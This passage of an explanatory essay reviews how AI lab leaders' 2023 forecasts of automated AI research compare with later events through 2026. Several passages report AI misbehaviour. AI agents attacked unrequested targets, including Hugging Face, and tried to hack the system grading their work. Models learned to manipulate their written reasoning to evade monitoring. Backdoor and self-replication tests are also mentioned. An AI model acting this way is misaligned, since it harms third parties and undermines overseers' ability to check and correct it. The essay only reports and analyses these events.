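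Unlike Amodei's remark in August, this estimate concerns performance across most tasks, so it should include much of AI research. But it sets only a very low minimum probability, "greater than 10%", so it will hardly have been wrong if no such system exists by March 2033. Anthropic used the figure to argue that the possibility deserved serious preparation, and a 10% chance is enough to support that argument. At the July hearing, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a similarly wide range, saying that human-level intelligence could be "within a few years or decades".

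The Responsible Scaling Policy of September explicitly mentions AI research. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter precautions at each level, and placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

To test for those early signs, Anthropic proposed tasks that would take a competent expert roughly two to eight hours, such as adding a feature to Flask, a tool for building websites, or retraining a small language model to insult anyone who asked for its birthday but otherwise behave normally. The model could use about $1,000 of computing power on each attempt. It passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it met the threshold if it passed half the tasks. A model with only a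 7% chance of success per attempt would have about an even chance of passing a task, so this threshold is much easier to meet than a 50% time horizon of the same length.

Anthropic expected the ASL-3 precautions to become relevant "in the next year or two". But a model could trigger them through misuse alone, so this was not a forecast that AI would work autonomously by 2025.

Anthropic listed "autonomous AI research" one level higher, in an early guess at what ASL-4 might involve. It described a model that would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program" if someone stole it. Despite the name, the criterion is how useful the model is, so a very good research assistant might qualify even if it couldn't work independently. A system that could automate science entirely might rank higher still. Anthropic gave no date for either. When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2023) said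 it had not yet defined ASL-4 because that level was "too far from present systems".

Anthropic also committed to forecasting each new model's abilities before training it, including the likelihood that the model would reach the next level. These forecasts would be much easier to check than the predictions Amodei made in interviews, but Anthropic intended them for its executives and board.

### What Anthropic told investors

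In April 2023, the technology news site TechCrunch quoted a fundraising deck in which Anthropic wrote that its models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". Anthropic also wrote that the companies training the best models of 2025/26 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles.

The years in that passage refer to the lead over competitors, not to the automation, though an investor would naturally have read the two together. TechCrunch mentioned assistants that could "perform research", but it listed them with assistants that answered emails and generated art, which suggests that "research" meant looking things up more than running experiments. The model Anthropic wanted to build next would take on the order of 10²⁵ calculations to train. The research group Epoch AI has estimated about twice that for GPT-4, which was already on sale, so the claims about 2025/26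 must have depended on later and larger models.

Anthropic sounded this certain when it was raising money, but in August Amodei told Patel that he was sceptical of any precise prediction and that "it's all going to be a mess".

The quoted passage also doesn't explain why competitors would be unable to catch up. One possible reason is that the best models would help build their successors, so an early lead would keep growing. Amodei described such a process to Patel as a snowball, in which models help improve the models until they do most of the work. If Anthropic had this in mind, it was telling investors that AI would be doing a large share of AI research by about 2026. The deck contained no forecast about automated research if Anthropic was instead thinking of the cost of chips or the advantage of winning customers early.

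## What did Altman and the heads of other labs predict in 2023?

The heads of the other labs mostly gave dates for something other than AI research. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the leaders of Google DeepMind talked about general intelligence, Elon Musk about new physics, Mustafa Suleyman about running a business, and Emad Mostaque about programming. The dates run from 2025 to 2033, and Altman and Musk also made well-known statements that gave no date. In February 2023, Altman wrote about AI contributing to alignment research, but he said only that this would happen in "the longer term".

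### From "the longer term" to ten years

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay of 24 February, Altman defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". He wrote that progress could hit a wall and that most expert predictions had been wrong so far. He also wrote that AGI "could happen soon or far in the future" (full text reposted as *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers).

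Altman wrote that OpenAI planned to use AI to help people evaluate the outputs of complex models in the shorter term, and to help them come up with better alignment techniques in the longer term. Less than five months later, Leike and Sutskever expanded the longer-term plan so that AI would do most of the alignment work, and set a goal of getting there in four years. The Superalignment deadline was new, since nothing in Altman's essay pointed to 2027.

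Altman also thought that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly. This prediction did not include a date for when such a system would exist.

Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest course was for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly, partly because labs would find it easier to coordinate. A commenter on the Alignment Forum suspected that this reasoning was a justification for what Altman wanted to do anyway, and thought the release of ChatGPT had sped up the race between labs and made coordination harder. People who hope AGI will come early, and whose company would profit from it, have two reasons to find early dates plausible.

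On 22 May 2023, Altman, Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that it was "conceivable" that within ten years, by May 2033, AI would "exceed expert skill level in most domains" and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. OpenAI had fewer than a thousand employees in 2023, so an AI with that much output and the right skills could do many times as much research as the company did.

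"Conceivable" is a very weak word, though, and it gives no probability, so the three could hardly be wrong even if nothing of the kind existed in 2033. They were arguing for an international authority that would inspect the most powerful AI projects, and that argument only required the danger to be possible. They also suggested that labs might agree to limit how fast AI capability grew each year, which would delay such systems.

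In 2025, Fortune quoted Altman as expecting that by 2030 there would be extraordinarily capable models that do things people cannot (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The date is earlier than 2033 and the wording is firmer than in 2023, but the capability is easier to reach, because an AI could do some things that no person can while falling well short of experts in most fields.

### Hassabis and Legg on general intelligence

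Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told a Wall Street Journal conference on 2 May 2023 that he expected "very capable, very general systems in the next few years" (Fortune, 2023). He saw no reason for progress to slow and concluded that AGI "could be just a few years, maybe within a decade away" (Fortune, 2023). The first forecast has no threshold, so almost any progress would satisfy it. The second covers any date from about 2026 to May 2033.

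Hassabis has long treated general intelligence as the route to scientific discovery. In 2010 he pitched investors a plan to solve intelligence and then use it "to solve everything else" (McDowell, 2026). That plan has no separate stage for automating AI research, and he gave no date for such automation at the conference.

His cofounder Shane Legg was far more specific. On 26 October Legg told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that there was "a 50% chance that we have AGI by 2028". He evidently meant the end of 2028, because he joked that somebody would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if AGI took longer, since research often runs into unexpected problems.

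Legg formed the forecast around 2001, long before the chatbots. Reading the futurist Ray Kurzweil had convinced him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. Legg reasoned that this growth would give people an incentive to find algorithms that could use it, and that during the 2020s developers would be able to train models on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime.

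In a 2011 blog post that Patel read out, Legg had described his forecast as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode (the single likeliest date) of 2025, provided that nothing like a nuclear war happened first. A log-normal distribution has a long tail of late dates, which pulls its mean above its median. Let T be the number of years after 2011, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of log T. Then:

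mean of T = e^(μ + σ²/2) = 17

mode of T = e^(μ − σ²) = 14

Solving these gives σ of about 0.36 and a median of about 16 years, or 2027. Taken literally, the 2011 forecast therefore gave AGI about a 22% chance of arriving by 2023 and about a 57% chance by 2028. Given that AGI had not arrived by 2023, the chance for 2028 was (57 − 22) / (100 − 22), or about 45%.

Legg's 50% estimate in 2023 was close to what he had implied twelve years earlier. Other leaders may have based their dates on unreleased models or the excitement after ChatGPT, but neither had much influence on his estimate. For the same reason, it provides little information about which skills would come first.

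Legg said the models of 2023 lacked episodic memory, the ability to learn a specific fact quickly and keep it, as a person remembers a new name the next day. He expected this to need a new architecture. He said they also lacked powerful search, which matters more for research. He thought language models mostly blended what people had already written, and that truly creative problem-solving required searching through many possibilities. His example was move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo identified the move as unlikely but plausible, and found by searching ahead that it was very good. Legg didn't expect AI to go beyond its training data until it had this kind of search, though he saw no big obstacle to adding it.

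Legg's definition of AGI makes his date harder to apply to research. He meant a machine that can do the cognitive things "that people can typically do", and most people can't do machine learning research. In a later interview, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he kept the 50% for a "minimal AGI" that can do what most people typically do. He expected "full AGI", which could also develop new scientific theories, three to six years later, or between 2031 and 2034 if the minimal version arrived in 2028. His 2023 date was therefore probably several years earlier than the one he would have given for an AI scientist.

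### New physics in three years

Of these leaders, Musk came closest to predicting when AI would do research of any kind, though his example was physics. The journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed him at the New York Times's DealBook Summit on 29 November 2023. In Rev's transcript, *DealBook Summit 2023 Elon Musk Interview* (2023), Sorkin reminds Musk that he had admitted to overstating how quickly things would happen, then asks how soon AGI will come.

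Musk took the question to mean an AI "smarter than the smartest human at anything", such as one that could write a novel as good as J.K. Rowling's, discover new physics or invent new technology. He said that "we're less than three years from that point". The three years ended on 29 November 2026.

Musk's prediction can be read loosely or strictly, because he joined his examples with "or" and "at anything" can mean at one thing or at everything. On the loose reading, a single invention or discovery is enough, and the prediction seems to have come true, since AI had produced new results in mathematics and physics by the deadline. The strict reading also requires AI to write the novel, and a physicist might not count a new calculation within a known theory as new physics.

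Musk also didn't say how much human help the AI could have. A scientist could choose the problem, direct the AI, check its answer and make a discovery with it, and the AI would still be a research assistant. He described a higher bar, an AI smarter than people with computers, but gave no date for that one.

His other statements that year were vaguer. When he launched his AI company xAI in July, he set out a plan to build "a good AGI" whose purpose would be to understand the universe, as Fortune (2023) reported. He gave no deadline for this. In early November he told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that AI would be able to do everything and that there would come a point where "no job is needed", as Taylor (2023) reported in *Elon Musk says AI will create a future*. That would include AI research, but he gave no date by which the prediction could be checked.

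Musk had reasons to talk as if the technology were close. He was building a rival to OpenAI, and he told Sorkin that AI was more dangerous than nuclear bombs and needed regulation.

### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

Suleyman, another DeepMind cofounder, ran the AI company Inflection in 2023. He thought the Turing test, in which an AI tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, was no longer useful because language models had passed it or nearly had. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023), published in MIT Technology Review on 14 July, he proposed giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months.

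The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. People would still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the contracts. Suleyman thought something like this "could be as little as two years away". He said the main technical obstacles were reliable memory and hierarchical planning, which means breaking a large aim into goals and subgoals and carrying them through. He also expected that a public conversation, and probably a pause, would be necessary before anyone released such a system.

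His two-year estimate therefore made July 2025 the earliest plausible date, and a pause could have delayed the result even if he had judged the technology correctly. Agents probably couldn't do it by then. An agent could divide months of business into shorter jobs, but it would have to do nearly all of them well. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, still failed every time on many software tasks that take an expert about two hours.

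Altman still spoke of AI managers in the future tense that autumn. In *My excellent Conversation with Sam Altman* (Cowen, 2025), he said an AI that could run OpenAI much better than he could "clearly will happen someday". He used the idea as a thought experiment for deciding how to organise the company. Running OpenAI is much harder than running a web shop, so the remark is only weak evidence about Suleyman's test.

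In January 2024, six months after the essay, Suleyman predicted at the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI would be able to create and run its own business within five years, according to a news article that a mailing list reposted as *Mustafa Suleyman's AI predictions*. This is compatible with the essay's two-year figure, because July 2025 was the earliest date he thought plausible and January 2029 was the latest he expected.

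The $1 million target makes the test vivid but measures ability poorly. An AI could do every part of the job competently, earn an ordinary 10% profit, and still fail. A mediocre one could pass by luck, since Suleyman set no limit on the number of attempts. If a system had a 5% chance of finding a hit product, twenty attempts would cost $2 million and give it a 64% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Even an AI that passed fairly might not be able to repeat the result, because many copies of it would soon be competing for the same customers.

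### No programmers in five years

Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, made the boldest claims about software. At a Goldman Sachs symposium in London in 2023, he predicted that there would be "no programmers in five years", or by 2028, according to Goldman Sachs' *Stability AI CEO says AI will prove more disruptive than the pandemic*. His company was best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, so he had less direct experience of frontier language models than Altman or Hassabis.

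Mostaque's evidence was that ChatGPT could pass a Google exam for software engineers and that AI was already writing 41% of new code on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The Decoder's *In five years, there will be no programmers left* reported that he also used the GitHub figure in an interview. Neither piece of evidence supports his conclusion well. An exam consists of short, well-defined problems, and AI can write a large share of code while programmers still decide which of its suggestions to accept. Mostaque himself compared AI to "a really talented intern with a bad memory", which describes an assistant to programmers rather than a replacement for them.

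In July he made an earlier and narrower prediction to analysts at the bank UBS. Fox Business' *AI will replace outsourced coders in India in 2 years* quotes him as saying outsourced coders in India "up to level three programmers will be gone in the next year or two", meaning by July 2025. Level three is a junior grade at companies such as Google.

On the same call, Mostaque said that AI would not do the work automatically but would act as a "co-pilot", so companies would need fewer people for classical programming. This contradicts the claim that the coders would be gone, because a co-pilot still needs a programmer to work with. GPT-5's failures on two-hour software tasks fit the co-pilot prediction, since programmers still had to assign, check and finish the work of such an unreliable agent. Mostaque's prediction for India was too strong as he worded it.

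Mostaque may still have been right that outsourcing companies would need fewer junior coders. Their hiring figures would be the natural test, but those also rise and fall with clients' budgets. He added that in France "you'll never fire a developer", which is another reason for caution about job counts. If labour law decides who keeps a job, employment can stay the same while the work changes completely.

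He later explained that by "no programmers" he had meant no traditional coders, which makes the 2028 prediction much easier to meet. If most programmers mainly tell AI what to build and review the result, traditional coding could nearly disappear without fewer people making software.

### From these dates to automated AI research

Each of these predictions implies a date for an automated AI researcher only with an added assumption about how the predicted ability relates to research. The table lists the assumption for each prediction.

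| Speaker and date in 2023 | Capability | Kind of statement | Falls due | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 24 February | AI that helps find alignment techniques | Plan | No date | A date, and that helping leads to doing |
| Hassabis, 2 May | General intelligence | Hedged forecast | About 2026 to May 2033 | General intelligence includes research skill |
| Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 22 May | Expert skill in most domains | Possibility | May 2033 | AI research is one of those domains |
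| Suleyman, 14 July | Turning $100,000 into $1 million | Earliest plausible date, with a pause likely | July 2025 or later | Skill at planning a business carries over to research |
| Musk, July | An AGI that seeks to understand the universe | Goal | No date | A date |
| Mostaque, July | Replacing junior outsourced coders in India | Forecast | July 2025 at the latest | Routine coding is most of research |
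| Legg, 26 October | What people can typically do | Forecast at 50% | End of 2028 | An AI with typical abilities can learn to do research |
| Musk, early November | Every job | Forecast | No date | A date |
| Musk, 29 November | A great novel, new physics or new technology | Forecast | 29 November 2026 | The AI works alone, and is as good at AI research |
| Mostaque, symposium | Replacing traditional programmers | Forecast | 2028 | AI can also choose and interpret experiments |

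Legg's forecast shows how much depends on the assumption, because it is the only one with a probability. Let G stand for AGI by the end of 2028 and R for automated AI research by the same date. Then:

P(R) = P(G) × P(R if G) + P(not G) × P(R if not G)

Two people can accept Legg's forecast in full and still give different chances of automated research. With P(G) at 50%, the overall chance is the average of the chance with AGI and the chance without it. Someone might put the first at 90%, since labs could run many copies of an AGI and train them for the job, and the second at 30%, since specialised agents might manage it, which gives 60%. A sceptic who thinks typical human abilities are rarely enough for research might choose 40% and 5%, which gives about 23%.

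The public debate of 2023 gave too little weight to the chance that AI could automate research without being AGI. An AI could do research even if it couldn't follow a film or remember a stranger's name, though Legg would have counted either failure against its being an AGI. Labs also have unusually good material for training agents to do AI research, because a program can run the code and measure the result.

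Discoveries made with AI in other sciences are weaker evidence about automating AI research than they may seem, because an AI can transform one science without being able to plan an experiment in another. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was already a major scientific tool in 2023, but Legg told Patel that such systems did not really feed into AGI.

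## What happened to the four-year goal, and which dates replaced it?

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, just over ten months into its four-year timeline. The company does not seem to have repeated the goal or formally withdrawn it. In October 2025, OpenAI announced two new dates for AI that does AI research in general, with alignment as one of several uses.

### The end of the team

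OpenAI's Superalignment team published its best-known paper, on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, in December 2023. That month, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, opened a $10 million grant programme for outside alignment researchers. According to the technology news site OODA Loop, the team was also supposed to help make other companies' models safer.

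By then the team had in practice lost Sutskever, one of its two leaders. He sat on the board that fired Altman in November 2023, voted for the firing and gave Altman the news. After OpenAI's staff rebelled, Altman returned and Sutskever left the board. Some reports said Sutskever still co-led the team remotely, but people familiar with its work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that Sutskever had no part in directing it after that November.

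OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. The company then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. The team had started with about 20 people.

Leike explained the resignation on X on 17 May, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Leike was also concerned that OpenAI was not on course to solve the hard problems ahead, but did not reject the idea of automating research. Leike ended by urging OpenAI's employees to "feel the AGI" and to act with the seriousness it deserved (Goldman, 2024).

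Later that month Leike joined Anthropic (Fortune, 2025) and said his new job would include automated alignment research. By August, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu had also left OpenAI (Fortune, 2024). They and Leike had written the 2022 post that first set out the approach.

### How much compute did the team get?

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI never gave it anything close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023. The team received a much smaller share in the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions.

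Five of the six said the team's chip shortage grew worse after the attempt to remove Altman, because the team no longer had anyone with enough influence to argue for its share. The sixth said the team had been short of chips from the start. If so, the boardroom conflict does not fully explain the shortage.

In April 2026 the New Yorker put a number on the team's share. It was around 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on the oldest hardware, according to a summary by the business newsletter Tech Brew. How far this fell short depends on what OpenAI had promised, which the team itself didn't know. One of Kahn's sources described three possible readings:

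| Reading of the pledge | Share due in the first year | What 1% to 2% amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 compute in every year | 20% | A tenth of the promise at most |
| A fifth in total, spread evenly | 5% | Two-fifths at most |
| A little for three years and the bulk in the fourth | 1% or 2% | On schedule |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, because 1% of OpenAI's growing total was more compute later than in July 2023. The third reading is a poor defence of OpenAI. On that reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team, but dissolving the team meant it couldn't receive the bulk of its compute in year four. The schedule would also have left the team short of compute during the two years in which Leike wanted to find out which alignment techniques worked.

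The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their OpenAI equity if they criticised the company. They may also have had grievances. But Leike complained publicly about compute, and OpenAI did not respond when Kahn asked for comment. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike's posts by thanking him, agreeing that safety work had to keep improving, and calling for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop", but they did not address the 20%. Kahn read their reply as shifting the emphasis from methods for future, more powerful models, which the Superalignment plan had prioritised, to tests of the models then in development.

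OpenAI also answered that it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm so that they would not work in isolation, Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Holmes thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Still, there is a case for the change, and Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, later gave evidence for it. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki wrote that concrete progress on alignment had usually come out of general AI research. Examples were reinforcement learning from human feedback and monitoring a model's written reasoning, which became possible only once OpenAI had built models that reason in writing.

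Leike had told Filan that if the team failed, it would have to admit it publicly. But after OpenAI spread the members across the company, nobody was responsible for reporting whether the goal had been met by July 2027.

OpenAI then stopped talking about the deadline. Altman and Pachocki didn't mention it when they presented the new goals in October 2025, and OpenAI's long progress report of September 2026 doesn't mention it either. The four-year goal therefore formally stands until July 2027, although the people who set it have left OpenAI and the team that was to meet it no longer exists.

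### An intern in 2026 and a researcher in 2028

On 28 October 2025, Altman and Pachocki gave the new dates in a livestream, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025). By September 2026 they wanted AI research interns able to "meaningfully accelerate" OpenAI's researchers with a large amount of compute. By March 2028 they wanted a system that could deliver larger research projects autonomously, which Altman called a "true automated AI researcher". In a post the next day, which Kellogg reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Altman added that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI.

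Both men hedged heavily. Pachocki said they might be quite wrong about the dates. Altman said OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before" and wrote in the post that "we may totally fail at this goal". A reporter for The Information nevertheless described the dates as a "very specific prediction", with some reason, since Altman called both dates "plausible" and Pachocki believed the first was quite close. The statement is best read as a goal that both men thought they had a fair chance of reaching.

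Pachocki explained the reasoning in terms of time horizons, and put the current models at about five hours, citing their results in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. Suppose that an intern needs a horizon of three working days, or 24 hours, and that a larger research project takes a person three months, or about 500 hours. The number of months d in which the horizon must double to grow from h₀ to h₁ in m months is:

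d = m / log₂(h₁/h₀)

Growing from 5 to 24 hours in the 11 months to September 2026 requires a doubling every 4.9 months, and growing from 24 to 500 hours in the next 18 months requires one every 4.1 months, so the two dates fit a single, slightly accelerating trend. But contest problems are short, exactly defined and easy to score, so a model that matches the best contestants over five hours may get far less done in five hours of research.

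Altman preferred these goals to arguing about AGI, a term he thought had become overloaded. They are easier to check than most of the 2023 statements because they have dates and at least a rough description of the work. But neither speaker said what share of projects the system must complete, how much help people could give, or who would judge the result. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the intern goal by its own measurements.

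In the same livestream, Altman thought it plausible that models would begin to make small scientific discoveries in 2026, and medium or larger ones by 2028. Pachocki thought superintelligence could be less than a decade away, which would mean before late 2035. In 2023 Leike and Sutskever had said it could arrive by the end of the decade, so the latest date in Pachocki's range is about five years after theirs.

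### How much of the change is a delay?

Leike had hoped the automated alignment researcher would be mostly done by about mid-2026. The March 2028 date is about 20 months later, and the two plans differ in other ways too.

| | Plan of July 2023 | Goals of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Roughly human-level alignment researcher | Research intern, then an automated AI researcher |
| Date | Mostly done by about mid-2026 | September 2026 and March 2028 |
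| Who makes the model capable enough | Someone else, inside or outside OpenAI | OpenAI's main research programme |
| Purpose | Aligning superintelligence | AI research, including alignment |
| Date for solving alignment | July 2027 | None |
| Who judges success | Outside experts must be convinced | OpenAI, in the case of the intern |

Leike's date depended on someone else building a capable machine learning researcher by then, which his team would make trustworthy. OpenAI's October 2025 goals set March 2028 as the date for an automated researcher. If the company doesn't expect one sooner, then one that could be trusted with alignment research was unlikely by mid-2026, however good the team's methods were. This part of the gap reflects the speed of AI progress more than the alignment work.

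The new system is also harder to build in one way, because it has to handle AI research generally. OpenAI had hoped in 2022 that a narrow alignment system would need human-level skill in only a few fields. The new system is easier to build in another way, because it could meet the 2028 goal by completing large projects on its own even if nobody knew whether to trust its work on alignment, whereas trust was half of the goal in the old plan.

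The alignment half does seem to be late. Leike wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align an automated researcher. In October 2025 Pachocki said the problem of giving an AI good values was "definitely not solved yet". Eleven months later, in *An Alien Mind*, he wrote that OpenAI's main way of checking its models, reading their written reasoning, was becoming less reliable. Models had become better at manipulating their reasoning and could do more without writing it down. Slow progress on capabilities can't excuse the delay, because alignment became harder as the models became more capable.

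The largest change is that OpenAI no longer gives a date for solving alignment. In 2023 Leike left roughly a year for the automated researcher to help solve it. If OpenAI still allowed one year, the new date would be about March 2029, but the company has made no such promise. Alignment was the automated researcher's whole purpose in 2023, whereas in *Research acceleration* (2026) OpenAI presents it as one possible use, saying that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

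OpenAI now has a team for recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. According to the advertisement *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, the team builds systems that "accelerate and ultimately conduct" research at OpenAI. Mowshowitz warned of something close to this in 2023, when he argued that a human-level alignment researcher could just as easily make AI more capable. Pachocki insists that alignment still comes first. He says the first of OpenAI's three main aims includes building an automated researcher and working with it on the alignment problem. He also says the company has held off improving its models at mathematics research because automated alignment research and self-improvement are more urgent. But if the same system does both alignment and capabilities research, whether alignment keeps up will depend largely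 on the share of chips given to each, and OpenAI has published no successor to the 20% pledge.

### Amodei's later dates

In 2023, Amodei gave no date for AI taking over research. The later statements predicted more capable AI and named years more freely. In the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including programming, and able to work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. A lab could run millions of copies, which Amodei called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer.

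An AI of that kind would clearly be an automated researcher, so the essay gave an earliest date for one. In February 2025, after an international AI summit in Paris, Amodei said the country of geniuses might arrive by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. The earliest date had not changed, but this was a much stronger claim because he was now almost certain of a latest date too.

The most exact forecast came in March 2025, when Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months (June to September 2025) and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve (March 2026). He did not say whose code he meant. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies", which is a weaker claim and covers only the companies where AI coding had gone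 furthest. If the forecast was about all programmers, it was therefore too early. Even if AI wrote all the code, it would not necessarily be doing the research.

Amodei first gave a date for research automation itself in January 2026. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI was already speeding up the development of its successors at Anthropic, and that it "may be" only one or two years until one generation of AI autonomously built the next. That range, January 2027 to January 2028, is earlier than OpenAI's date for a less independent system, but Amodei gave it only as a possibility, whereas OpenAI's date is a target.

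Patel interviewed Amodei again in February 2026 and asked what had changed in three years. Amodei said the underlying technology had progressed "about as I expected", give or take a year or two, but that they would not have predicted the specific direction of code. That margin is wide, since it would stretch the two-to-three-year window of the best-known 2023 forecast to anywhere from immediately to five years. The admission about code is more informative, because AI research consists largely of writing and running code. It also fits Amodei's 2023 warning that the general trend was predictable but the arrival of particular skills was not.

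Other leaders' dates moved in different directions. In 2023 Hassabis thought AGI might be just a few years away, but in March 2025 he put it at about five to ten years, or 2030 to 2035. Musk moved his date earlier, from a November 2023 prediction of an AI smarter than the smartest human within three years to a March 2024 prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025. GPT-5's failures on two-hour software tasks in 2025 count against this later forecast. Legg kept to a 50% chance by 2028, though for the minimal version of AGI.

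### Calls to slow down

In January 2026 Amodei still called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep developing it. By the summer, several of the people who had set dates for automated research were asking for ways to delay it.

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei and Pachocki both signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The letter did not yet ask for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) described tools to slow development if that ever became necessary. The next day, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down.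 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the labs turned to the government because a lab that slows down alone falls behind, even though each might prefer that all of them slow down.

The question became more urgent when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the system that graded their work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security. On 6 September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

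Six days later Amodei joined the call in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He cited the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing role in building its successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The essay proposed three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would try to reach a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

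Amodei also said a slowdown had made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. He argued that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought the models of 2026 were worth studying, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The bacteria comparison is too strong, because Leike's team had planned several useful experiments for the models it had, including training one to deceive its supervisors. But Leike had found GPT-4 of little help with alignment research, and waiting in 2023 would not have provided a better assistant.

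Berkowitz reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. They had not agreed on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start slowing down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the call to slow down was a bid for rules that would favour them. Amodei had conceded that the democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed, so the January objection had become a limit on the plan.

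Amodei answered part of Sacks's challenge on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The essay outlined legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, but still rejected a pause. Anthropic also took two steps itself, which Parekh summarises in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also would not use any model that advances the frontier for research on making AI more capable until 14 days after training that model. Amodei proposed that the law set this wait at 60 to 90 days.

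Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, found the 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of models lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic's rule would then add 84 days in total. The proposed law would add 360 to 540 days, which just reaches the year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because a lab could keep working with its previous model during each wait.

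Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks even a year or two would be far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and that America's lead over China is nowhere near that long. Lifland says the labs' "nebulous plans" to have AI speed up safety research do not change this estimate. Leike's 2023 plan was an early and unusually detailed example of such a plan. The group wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international agreement.

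OpenAI's data suggest that a partial slowdown is easy to get around. In August 2026 the company restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, to more secure computers. OpenAI reports that in the following week the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved to other models and made up about 85% of the drop. The figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

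OpenAI has kept the March 2028 date. It reported strong progress towards an automated AI researcher on the same day that Pachocki published his essay expressing hope for slowdowns. It also said it would slow or stop development if it could not make its systems safe enough. If March 2028 passes without such a researcher, the cause could be a technical obstacle or a decision to wait, and only the first would count against the forecast.

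## What research can AI agents do in 2026?

By November 2026, the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days for a skilled person. Kinniment and colleagues measured these horizons in METR's report of 20 November, using new and harder tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and they estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months. Judged by task length alone, agents have reached the second rung of the ladder, the automated research intern, whose tasks can take a skilled researcher a few days.

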